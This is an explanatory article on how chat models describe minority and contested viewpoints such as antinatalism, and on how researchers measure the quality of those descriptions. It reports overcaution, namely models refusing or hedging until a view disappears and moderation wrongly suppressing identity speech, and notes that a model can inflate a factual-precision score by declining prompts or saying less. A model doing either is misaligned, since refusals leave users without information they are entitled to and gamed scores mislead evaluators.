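# How language models represent minority and contested intellectual viewpoints

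## What it means to represent a minority viewpoint

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users in conversation. People ask them what a small religion, a philosophical school or a disputed social movement believes, and for some users the answer may be the only account of that viewpoint they ever read. Computer scientists, philosophers, legal scholars and media scholars have studied how good these accounts are and where they go wrong.

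A user might ask a language model, "What do antinatalists believe?" The entry *Anti-Natalism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines antinatalism as the view that it is always or usually wrong to have children. The view's best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, starts from four claims: the presence of pain is bad, the presence of pleasure is good, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, and the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. He concludes that never existing is better than existing in terms of pain and no worse in terms of pleasure, so coming into existence is a harm even to someone whose life goes well. Other antinatalists argue that nobody can consent to being born, or that new people will harm other people, animals and the environment.

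A good answer about Benatar's antinatalism has to preserve his distinctions. Benatar separates a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and thinks that many lives are worth continuing. He also holds that contraception and early abortion are morally required but that the law should not compel them. An answer that omits these points misrepresents a claim about procreation as a claim about the living or a proposal for legislation. The answer should also attribute objections to the people who make them. For instance, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz replies that the absence of pain is "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". On this view, pain and pleasure are symmetrical, and Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow.

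An answer that gave only Benatar's argument for antinatalism would be accurate about Benatar but would miss much of what other antinatalists think. Jack Jiang, an anthropologist who has interviewed antinatalists in Japan, reports in SAPIENS's *In Japan, the Philosophical Stance Against Having Children* that they regard childlessness as a duty, unlike many people who are childfree by choice. Critics call them selfish and nihilistic, but one of them, a 27-year-old art student, told Jiang that having a child for the sake of the country, or for care in old age, treats the child as a tool. She was also sceptical of the American antinatalists who look forward to other species flourishing after humanity has gone.

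### Few adherents, little text, and dispute

A minority viewpoint is a position that few people in a stated population hold. A view can be held by few people, obscure, or controversial without having either of the other two properties.

Judaism has few adherents. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) puts the number of Jews at 14.8 million, about 0.2 percent of the world's population. But people have written commentary, history and argument about Judaism for two thousand years, so a language model has plenty of text to learn from.

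A view can also have many potential holders but little written about it. There are 1.2 billion Hindus, but little has been written about what Hindu ethics implies about Benatar's asymmetry argument for antinatalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars of religion have said little about antinatalism, and that what non-Western ethical theories imply about its arguments is an open question.

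A viewpoint is contested if people dispute its truth, its worth or how to describe it, even if many people hold it and much has been written about it. For example, the resurrection of Jesus is a central belief of Christianity, the world's largest religion, with 2.3 billion members, but most non-Christians do not accept it.

People also dispute who counts as an antinatalist. Morioka (2021), in *What Is Antinatalism?*, dates the current meaning of the word to 2006; before that, it usually had to do with population control. The abstract of *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) proposes that people who want fewer births, rather than none, should be called selective pronatalists. *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland*, an online survey of 1,240 people in January 2022, classed anyone who had no children and wanted none as antinatalist, which came to 38 percent. That definition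 includes a person who simply prefers a quiet house and excludes a parent who has come to believe that procreation is wrong. The survey links antinatalism in women to factors including fear of pregnancy complications and dissatisfaction with medical services. A model trained on both this survey and Benatar's work could easily present such worries as part of the philosophy.

Religion shows why one must always name the population when calling a view a minority view. Pew found that 75.8 percent of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, but only 10 percent of people in China did. Jews are a tiny minority worldwide and a majority in Israel. The breadth of the categories also matters. By Pew's count, 20 percent of people live as religious minorities in their own countries, but this excludes Shiites in mostly Sunni countries because Pew counts all Muslims together. Even a majority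 view may be missing from models' answers. Religious belief is a majority position worldwide, but when Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put everyday ethical questions to 27 chat models in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, the answers seldom mentioned religion.

### Four tasks

That result concerns only whether a model mentions a view unasked. A model that can explain confession or the Ramadan fast on request may still leave both out of its advice to someone who feels guilty. Representing a viewpoint can mean at least four different tasks, which prompts related to antinatalism can illustrate. "What do antinatalists believe?" calls for a description. "Should we have a second child?" tests whether the model brings up antinatalism without being asked about it. "Argue with me as an antinatalist would" calls for the model to speak as an adherent. "Is Benatar right?" calls for a judgment.

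Doing one of these well is weak evidence that a model can do another. To speak as an adherent, a model must choose one voice from a varied group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which models simulating members of underrepresented groups misrepresented them and made them too alike. The groups in that research differed in age, gender and disability, so it applies to philosophies and religions only by analogy.

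*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared people's and models' seven-point credibility ratings of a scientist and a spiritual leader who make the same vacuous New Age statements. People rated the scientist higher, at 4.34 versus 3.69, but in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format, the models rated the spiritual leader higher. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, leaving them just as empty, the spiritual leader's rating fell in every combination, by 0.40 to 4.60 points. The ratings seem to reflect whether the words suit the speaker's role, which has little to do with whether they are true. A model could therefore describe a spiritual teaching accurately but judge its credibility poorly.

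### The main faults

An answer about a viewpoint can go wrong in several ways, and later research mostly concerns one or another of these:

- Fabrication: the answer credits the view with claims, texts or people that do not exist or do not belong to it.
- Omission: the answer leaves out a viewpoint that a stated standard says is relevant to the question.
- Flattening: the answer presents a group's varied views as if its members all thought alike.
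- Unequal treatment: the model attaches caveats, a tone or a demand for evidence to one view that it does not attach to a comparable one.
- Refusal or excessive hedging: the model declines to answer, or qualifies so much that the view disappears.

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, cites work on "hallucination gaps", meaning that models invent more facts about minority groups than about others. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested on summarizing sets of 1,000 opinions represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on models and politics, reports that automated moderation wrongly suppresses speech about identity more often than other speech, and that models from China refuse political questions more often than models from elsewhere.

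A model that declines to answer whenever it has little knowledge of a viewpoint will fabricate less, but it will refuse most often when asked about the viewpoints with the least written about them.

Omission has to be defined relative to a stated standard, because every finite answer leaves out nearly everything. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out what such a standard must contain. Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify what the output plays down (which can be a group, an idea or a perspective), what knowledge the output should reflect, what a better output would look like, and which undesirable social pattern the output helps to reproduce. A translation does not erase a fact that was missing from the original. A general question-answering system trained only on English text is a harder case, since its users may reasonably expect it to know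 about traditions written about mainly in other languages.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers build a chat model in stages, and each stage can introduce faults. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. Each appearance of a claim pushes these numbers in the same direction, so a claim found in thousands of documents is reinforced far more often than a claim found in one. The finished model does not normally consult the documents again, so when it explains Benatar, it composes a likely account from these adjusted numbers. If an author is rarely discussed, that account can be fluent but wrong.

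A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and written rules. Anthropic describes Claude's written constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the corresponding document for ChatGPT as a formal framework for model behavior. During post-training, a developer can influence how readily a model takes sides, how much it hedges and which subjects it declines to discuss.

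A view can therefore be missing from a model's output for different reasons. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) points to research in which models overrepresented the perspectives that were common in their training data and dropped the rare ones. Its explanation leaves open whether the models never encoded the rare perspectives or encoded them but didn't produce them. Asking a model about a view directly can help tell these apart, since a model that describes the view well must have learned something about it.

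Many chat models also use retrieval, in which the system searches for documents, usually on the web, and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) used typical instructions in its experiments, requiring the model to answer in three to five sentences, use only the retrieved documents and base each substantive claim on them. Retrieval can supply facts that pretraining missed. But if the search returns five articles by critics of antinatalism, a model that follows such instructions exactly will write a well-sourced account of antinatalism as its critics describe it.

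The number of people who hold a view affects how a language model represents it only indirectly, through what they and others write and through who rates the model's responses and drafts its rules.

### What is at stake for adherents and readers

Researchers who study bias in AI call harm done by description "representational harm." *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition in which such harm arises when a system portrays certain groups of people worse than others, degrades them, or treats them as if they did not exist. The term dates from 2017, when researchers distinguished these harms from allocational ones, in which a system denies people something such as a loan or a job. The idea that absence can be a harm goes back to work on television in the 1970s.

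Corvi and colleagues also distinguish a system's behaviors (stereotyping, demeaning and erasure) from the resulting harm, which is to entrench a hierarchy in which some groups have more power or status than others. This account fits a persecuted religion well but a philosophical position less well, because people who hold an unpopular thesis in ethics need not be an oppressed group. Corvi and colleagues do allow for narrower hierarchies involving subcultures and interest groups. But even if nobody oppresses antinatalists, they have grounds to object when a chat model describes them as people who hate children, because the description is false.

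The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "epistemic injustice" to mean wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. One kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credence. Another, hermeneutical injustice, arises, as *Equity Bias* (2026) summarizes it, when gaps in a society's shared understanding prevent people from making sense of their experience and expressing it. The Japanese antinatalists whom Jiang met explain themselves using the word *ikizurasa*, roughly the pain of living. An English answer that called their position "depression" would remove that concept.

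Readers also lose access to arguments they might have wanted to weigh. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) contends that minority frameworks are "not censored but absorbed": they are in the training data but are less prominent in the output. It draws on a ruling against Italy in which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires diversity in what broadcasters actually transmit, not just formal access to the channel. The analogy is imperfect because chat model users, unlike television viewers, can ask follow-up questions. But users have to know that there is something to ask about, and fewer people now go on to the sources. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites a Pew finding that people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked through about half as often.

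### The case against wide coverage

A model should not necessarily mention every view it can. Journalists use the term false balance for presenting opposing positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one, and *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites evidence that including a verifiably false position can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it. One question on which Wingate and colleagues fault the models is "How old is the universe?" The model whose answer they print gave 13.8 billion years and the measurements behind the figure. They object that it did not mention creation narratives, including young-earth ones. Many readers will think the model was right to leave these narratives out.

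Evidence on how models handle minority viewpoints is mixed. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), leading models raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers instructed them to mislead. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the effect, and participants who saw a correction straight afterwards typically ended up believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start. The study tested deliberate persuasion, and a plain description of what conspiracy theorists believe may well have no such effect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat into false balance when users expressed doubt about science. None did, and a Llama model responded to doubt with nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus.

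The worry about false credit is strongest when a model mentions a view unasked, because the mention itself suggests that the view deserves attention. It is much weaker when someone has asked what the view's adherents think. The worry also depends on the kind of claim, and a single viewpoint can contain several kinds. Benatar's asymmetry is a claim about value, so no measurement could settle it. His other main argument is that people are glad to be alive largely because they remember the good better than the bad and overrate their own lives. This argument relies on psychological research, so an answer that presents it should also say how well the research supports it, and that the philosopher David DeGrazia takes the same widespread gladness as evidence that most lives are worth having.

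## How descriptions are judged

Researchers could judge a chat model's explanation of antinatalism in at least four ways. They could check each claim against a trusted source (factual precision), count how many of the view's main points the explanation includes (coverage), or ask antinatalists whether they would accept it as a statement of their view (recognition). They could also compare it with the same model's explanation of a comparable view, such as the belief that people ought to have children (equal treatment). An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

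### Factual precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a widely used method for measuring factual precision. A single sentence often mixes truth and error, as about 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences did in their data. They therefore split an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each statement against a chosen source. The score for one answer is:

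factual precision = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over all the prompts that it answers. Prompts that it declines don't count.

Min and colleagues tried the method on biographies that three systems wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model roughly split the biographies into claims, one group of freelancers refined the split, and another group labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5 percent. Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and three assumptions.

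Min and colleagues' method assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. They chose biographies because these roughly meet the conditions, and they warn that the method does not apply to debatable facts or to sources that often conflict.

Despite that warning, many claims about contested viewpoints can be checked if they are attributed. Anyone can check whether Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even though no source can settle whether it is. A description of a viewpoint consists largely of attributed claims like this one, so the method can work if the person or program that splits the answer keeps the words "Benatar argues that" attached to what follows. Some claims will still be hard to check because readers disagree about what an author meant. A movement's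 own writings may also contradict each other, which violates the third assumption.

The method also measures whether a particular source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 23 percent of them, the annotators had found no direct contradiction, but the page didn't mention the fact when it should have. Another 10 percent were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. For example, Wikipedia said that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but on the newspaper's page rather than his. This problem will probably affect a small movement with a short encyclopedia entry, or none, more than a famous person, so a model could describe the movement correctly and still get a low score.

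A model can also raise its factual precision by making fewer claims. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the precision score with the share of prompts that a model declines and the average number of claims in its answers.

### Coverage and validity

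To measure what an answer leaves out, researchers need a list of what it should have included. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on how models should handle human disagreement. One aim in this literature is Overton pluralism, under which an answer should present the whole range of reasonable views on a question. Wu and Bodhwani test for it with two fractions. The reference set is the list of viewpoints that people actually support or regard as defensible:

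coverage = viewpoints in both the answer and the reference set ÷ viewpoints in the reference set

validity = viewpoints in both the answer and the reference set ÷ viewpoints in the answer

Coverage alone rewards padding, because adding a viewpoint to an answer can never lower its coverage. A model that listed every position it could generate, including some that nobody holds, might get a perfect score. Validity, however, falls with each added viewpoint that matches nothing in the reference set. Evaluators must also merge paraphrases when they count, or a model could raise its validity by stating one good point three times. People rarely word a view identically, so evaluators have to decide which statements mean the same thing.

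The same arithmetic works for the points within a single viewpoint. In an invented example, a model's answer on antinatalism contains 12 claims, and a checker finds support for 10, so its factual precision is 10/12, or 83 percent. The 12 claims make five points: Benatar's asymmetry, the argument from consent, the argument from harm to others, the distinction between starting a life and continuing one, and a demand that governments limit births by law. The last point is false and accounts for both unsupported claims. The other four points are all in the reference set of eight, so the answer's coverage is 4/8, or 50 percent, and its validity is 4/5, or 80 percent.

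If a second model produces 20 points and seven of them match the reference set, its coverage is 88 percent and its validity is 35 percent. Coverage alone would rank it well above the first model, although a reader would have to pick the seven relevant points out of 20.

The first answer also shows the problem with weighting all claims equally. Only two of its 12 claims are wrong, but from those two a reader would conclude that antinatalists want to coerce people. Two wrong dates would have lowered the score by the same amount.

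Some researchers ask instead whether a model reproduces the share of people who hold each view. Wu and Bodhwani show that a low error score on this test can hide the loss of a minority view. In their example, 70 percent of a group choose one answer, 20 percent a second and 10 percent a third, while the model predicts 70, 30 and zero. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, adds up the differences and halves them. The result is 0.1 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, which looks small even though the model gives no weight to a view held by one person in ten.

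### Who writes the reference set

An answer's coverage score depends heavily on who wrote the reference set. The table below shows the first invented answer's scores against five invented reference sets, built from points about antinatalism mentioned earlier.

| Basis of the list | Points on the list | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry | Asymmetry; consent; harm to others; starting versus continuing a life; people overrate their lives; no legal compulsion; Metz's objection; DeGrazia's objection | 4 of 8 | 50% |
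| Benatar's own arguments | Asymmetry; starting versus continuing a life; people overrate their lives; a duty to use contraception; no legal compulsion | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Interviews with Japanese antinatalists | Childlessness as a duty; a child must not be a tool; *ikizurasa*; doubts about hopes for other species | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Critics | Asymmetry; Metz's objection; DeGrazia's objection; selfishness; nihilism | 1 of 5 | 20% |
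| A scholar's history of the movement | The word's change of meaning; disputes over who counts; asymmetry; consent; harm to others; starting versus continuing a life | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The same answer scores from zero to 67 percent, depending on which list is used to judge it. The two lists based on adherents also differ, because a philosopher defending a thesis and an art student explaining her life emphasise different things.

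Each kind of author has a typical weakness. Adherents know what matters to them, but those who publish may not speak for those who don't, and few point out the weaknesses in their position. Critics supply objections but tend to describe the version of the view that is easiest to attack. Encyclopedia writers try to be balanced but depend on existing scholarship, and little of it covers, for example, what non-Western ethics implies about antinatalism. Scholars choose topics that are of interest in their discipline.

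The choice between them should depend on the user's question. If someone asks what antinatalists believe, the fairest list would draw on several kinds of antinatalist, but if they ask whether Benatar is right, the list must include his critics. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers should consider who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them relevant and how these people settled their disagreements.

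Few researchers have tried lists of this kind. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible papers that measured Overton pluralism, one of which introduced OvertonBench, a test of general answers. All four took their standard from a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup, so we cannot use them to judge how well models cover the range of opinion inside a small religion.

### Recognition by adherents

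An answer might pass both of these checks and still sound to adherents like an outsider's account. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test for this on Econlib (2011). The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, answered that one could measure this. He adapted the Turing test, which a computer passes if a human judge cannot reliably tell it from a person. To pass Caplan's "ideological Turing test", someone must state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

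AI developers have since taken up the ideological Turing test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had standing instructions for Claude to be able to pass the test when a user asks it to present opposing views.

The test works only if the judges don't know who wrote what. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, tried to write as a liberal soon after Caplan proposed it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than thought he had succeeded. But they already knew his real politics, which made them wary.

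Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a blind version of the test in Britain on veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. They asked 600 people to write three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

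The researchers used two standards. A reason met the absolute standard if a person who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It met the relative standard if its rating at least matched the average for reasons from real adherents, rounded to the nearest point on a seven-point scale. Vegans pretending to be non-vegans passed 32 percent of the time by the absolute standard and 71 percent by the relative one. The rates differed because non-vegans rated even reasons from their own side at only 4.49 out of 7. Anyone testing a chat model this way therefore needs statements from real adherents for comparison, since a low score may otherwise only mean that members of the group disagree with each other.

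By the relative standard, about 54 percent of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism. These rates may slightly overstate the imitators' skill, because the researchers removed sarcastic and insulting remarks and put everything into the first person before showing it to the raters. The raters also said whether they agreed with a reason, which is different from whether it sounded authentic, since a vegan might often hear an argument from other vegans and still think it is a bad one.

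Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* tested whether readers can tell real political statements from fake ones. In 2019, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and half of them were told to lie. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. A statistical model got about 70 percent right, so the real and fake statements differed in ways the readers missed.

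If Republicans can't tell real Republicans from fake ones, it is much less impressive for a chat model to fool them. Before relying on a panel of adherents, researchers should find out whether the panel can spot a bad imitation. Longer statements or live questioning might make imitations easier to spot. The result may also not apply to obscure views. Americans hear about the two parties all the time and can easily reproduce the usual slogans, but few people could improvise 100 words as a Bahá'í or an antinatalist.

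The economist Noah Smith objected on Noahpinion (2014) that people can pass the test by memorising. He copied an answer about the "action axiom" of Austrian economics, a free-market school, from the Mises Institute's website and admitted he had no idea what it meant. He thought it might well convince an Austrian economist with a little rewording. The objection is especially strong for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of adherents' writing. But a faithful paraphrase would serve someone who only wants to know what Austrian economists say, whether or not its source understood it. Understanding matters when the user asks a follow-up question that the website doesn't answer.

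Smith also pointed out that someone other than the person running the test has to certify who is an authentic member of the group. People disagree about who counts as an antinatalist, so the choice of judges could decide the result. A pass shows only that one statement sounds like one adherent, not that the model knows the range of opinion in the group, and a stereotype might pass more easily than a real believer with unusual views. Adherents may also approve of an inaccurate description because it is flattering.

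### Equal treatment of comparable views

Researchers test for equal treatment by comparing answers in pairs. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the goal as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare. A language model then grades the pair of answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic concedes experts don't agree on what counts as political bias or how to measure it.

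The two requests must differ only in the viewpoint, because small differences in wording can distort the comparison. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions that used one side's vocabulary or the other's. Changing only the contested terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2 percent for closed ones. So if one prompt asks about "sparing children from suffering" and the other about "having a family", the answers may differ because of the phrasing rather than because of antinatalism.

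Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, avoid much of this problem by swapping two names in a fixed sentence. A simulated user says that they have belonged to one religion all their life, feel drawn to another and would like the model's thoughts. The next prompt reverses the two religions. With 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, this makes 182 ordered pairs, which the researchers put to 20 models. A judge rated each of the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each religion, the researchers took the average rating for joining it and the average rating for leaving it:

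asymmetry = the average, over all religions, of the gap between the joining and leaving ratings

If a model's answers about joining a religion averaged 5.5 and its answers about leaving it averaged 3.5 (invented figures), that religion would contribute a gap of 2. A model that urges caution about every conversion scores near zero, as does one that welcomes every conversion. Israelsen and colleagues regard both approaches as defensible.

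The researchers found gaps in every model, but they don't call all of them bias. For instance, some religions don't accept new members, and it is accurate for a model to mention this. A low asymmetry score doesn't show that a model is well informed, because two equally shallow answers would also score low.

### Raters and their own leanings

All four standards rely on the judgment of people who have views of their own. Iazdi (2023) studied this among Brazilian economists in *Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT*. Economists often call the dominant, neoclassical school "orthodox" and the schools that reject it, such as Marxist and feminist economics, "heterodox". In Brazil, heterodox economists teach at many leading universities and publish in the main journals, so they are far less marginal there than in the United States.

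In April 2023 Iazdi sent Brazilian graduate programmes in economics a questionnaire containing five unattributed statements on economic policy. Iazdi had compiled two from remarks by Paulo Guedes, a former economy minister with a reputation for orthodoxy, and Fernando Haddad, the finance minister at the time. The other three were ChatGPT's answers about interest rates, income tax and inequality. The economists rated each statement, and then themselves, from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox).

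On average, the 83 people who remained after exclusions placed ChatGPT's answers at 3.60 on interest rates, 4.94 on tax and 5.72 on inequality. The overall average of 4.76 was close to the neutral midpoint, and Iazdi concluded that ChatGPT was fairly impartial.

The economists tended to see their own leaning in ChatGPT's answers, rather than that of the opposing camp. Economists who rated themselves one point more heterodox rated the answers 0.17 points more heterodox on average. Iazdi limited this analysis to the 67 respondents who had rated Haddad at least three points more heterodox than Guedes, as a check that they understood the scale in roughly the same way.

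The effect was modest, with self-ratings explaining about 9 percent of the variation. Respondents who rated themselves most heterodox seemed to break the pattern by rating the answers as somewhat less heterodox, but the evidence for this is weak. Most respondents were heterodox, with self-ratings of 8 to 10, so the study provides little evidence about how orthodox economists would have reacted. It also covered only three topics and one early version of ChatGPT.

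Even so, the study's results cast doubt on its verdict of impartiality. By Iazdi's fitted line, a panel of economists who rate themselves at 5 would place ChatGPT's answers at about 4.7, and a panel at 9 would place them at about 5.3. The first panel would call the text slightly orthodox, and the second would call the same text slightly heterodox. Researchers who use human raters should therefore recruit them from several camps and publish each camp's results separately.

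### LLM judges

Human judgment is also expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography and estimated that checking 6,500 would have cost $26,000. Most large studies therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. The researchers write a scoring guide and give it to the judge with each answer. They then compare a sample of the judge's scores with human ratings to check whether the scores are valid.

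Min and colleagues found that a judge's reliability depends greatly on the information it is given. When ChatGPT marked claims as true or false from memory, it gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 82.1 percent, almost double the 42.5 percent from human checkers. When it also received relevant passages from Wikipedia, its score for them fell to 47.6 percent. Most of its mistakes were accepting claims that the source did not support.

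Israelsen and colleagues report one of the more careful checks on a judge in research on viewpoints. They first had six language models rate answers and chose GPT 5.4 as the judge because its ratings agreed best with those of the other five. Six people, apparently members of the research group, then independently rated 28 of the answers, four from each point on the judge's seven-point scale. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.96 among the people and 0.90 between the judge and their consensus. The judge's rating was within one point of theirs in 88 percent of the comparisons.

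These figures are good, but they are based on less than 1 percent of the 3,640 answers, or between one and two answers per model on average. Sampling evenly across the scale also tends to raise the correlation, because raters can more easily agree on how to rank a strongly encouraging answer and a strongly discouraging one than two answers near the middle. Colleagues who have worked on the same project may also share an understanding of "encouraging" that a Sikh or a Jehovah's Witness would not, so using raters from the 14 groups would have made the test stronger.

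The judge and the people disagreed about Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, by an average of 0.8 points. The paper contradicts itself about the direction. It first states that the judge found Gemini's answers more encouraging than the people did, but then explains the gap by saying that the people found them strongly encouraging while the judge tended to find them discouraging. The disagreement arose because Gemini often suggested combining the user's old and new religions, and described a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The people took this as support for the change, since the user would gain new beliefs, while the judge took it as resistance, since the user would keep the old ones. Religions differ on whether someone can join a new religion without leaving the old one, and a judge can't express that on a seven-point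 scale.

Two LLM judges can also apply the same standard differently. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts that Claude had graded for political even-handedness. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Claude's grading had put Llama 4 at 66 percent, far below the other models, and part of that gap may depend on which judge is used.

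LLM judges are likely to do worst on views that their training text barely covers, and the models they grade learned from much the same kind of text. If that text contains little about a small religion, a model may invent a doctrine and the judge may rate it as plausible, so the two models' agreement would look like confirmation. Choosing a judge because it agrees with other language models does not protect against a gap that they all share. Giving the judge a source helps, but if the source is a short encyclopedia entry, the judge may reject true claims that the entry omits.

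Unfamiliarity can also distort coverage scores, because the judge has to identify which statements express the same point. A judge unfamiliar with Benatar might treat "this life was not worth starting" and "this life is not worth continuing" as paraphrases, and credit an answer for a distinction that the answer missed. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. High agreement on well-known religions or American politics does not replace that check. A researcher could also plant errors in descriptions of the view, have adherents confirm that they are errors, and count how many the judge catches.

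## Which viewpoints reach the training text

During pretraining, a model can learn about a viewpoint only from the text its developers collected and kept, called the corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, and developers discard far more web text than they keep.

A small religious community in Lisbon might have a book its founder wrote in the 1970s, a newsletter its members have printed ever since, a private messaging group where they argue about doctrine, and a website in Portuguese with a few pages in English. A model trained on all of this would have a good basis for describing the community, but some of it drops out at almost every step between publication and training.

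### What a crawler can find

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Its crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, cannot copy a newsletter that exists only on paper. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web. From a random sample of a million addresses, they estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from the previous decade. When a movement's main texts are older, someone must have typed or scanned them since for the crawler to copy them.

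Collections of books fill some of the gap, but they are not a representative sample of published work. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) looked at Books3, which seems to come from a file-sharing download of copyrighted e-books. The most common authors in it were American and British, especially writers of romance, mystery and children's books. The researchers mention L. Ron Hubbard, who wrote popular fiction and founded Scientology, but don't say how many of his titles in the collection are religious. Still, few new religions have a founder with so many books in circulation.

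Developers now also recover text from scanned pages. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the Allen Institute for AI collected 238 million PDF files. Its crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, so it would be more likely to find a sociologist's article about the Lisbon community than the founder's book. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further step that drops scanned pages with little self-contained information, such as indexes and bare reference lists. Losing those pages does a movement little harm, but the report's example of a poor source is a children's book with many pictures and few words, and members of a small religion may explain their beliefs most simply in such a book.

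Crawlers normally copy only what a visitor can see without logging in, so they don't collect anything from the private messaging group. Members may be glad of that, but it means the training text includes the website they wrote for outsiders and none of the arguments they have among themselves. Those arguments would help the model avoid presenting their views as uniform.

Filtering by language removes much more text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied a standard English filter to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2 percent of the text was left. The Olmo 3 team kept only English text, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept only English and Chinese, so neither model's web text would include the community's Portuguese pages. Some researchers build corpora for smaller languages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents one for European Portuguese, drawn from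 Portugal's national web archive. It has 41 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about one for every 145 in Olmo 3's training mix, and 85 percent come from media and blogs.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which pages each crawler may read, but compliance is voluntary. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced these files from 2016 to April 2024 across 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open corpora. The share of text from domains that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5 to 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it reached 20 to 33 percent. News sites had the highest share, with bans covering nearly 45 percent of their text in the largest domains, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Terms of service restricted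 45 to 55 percent of all the text, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

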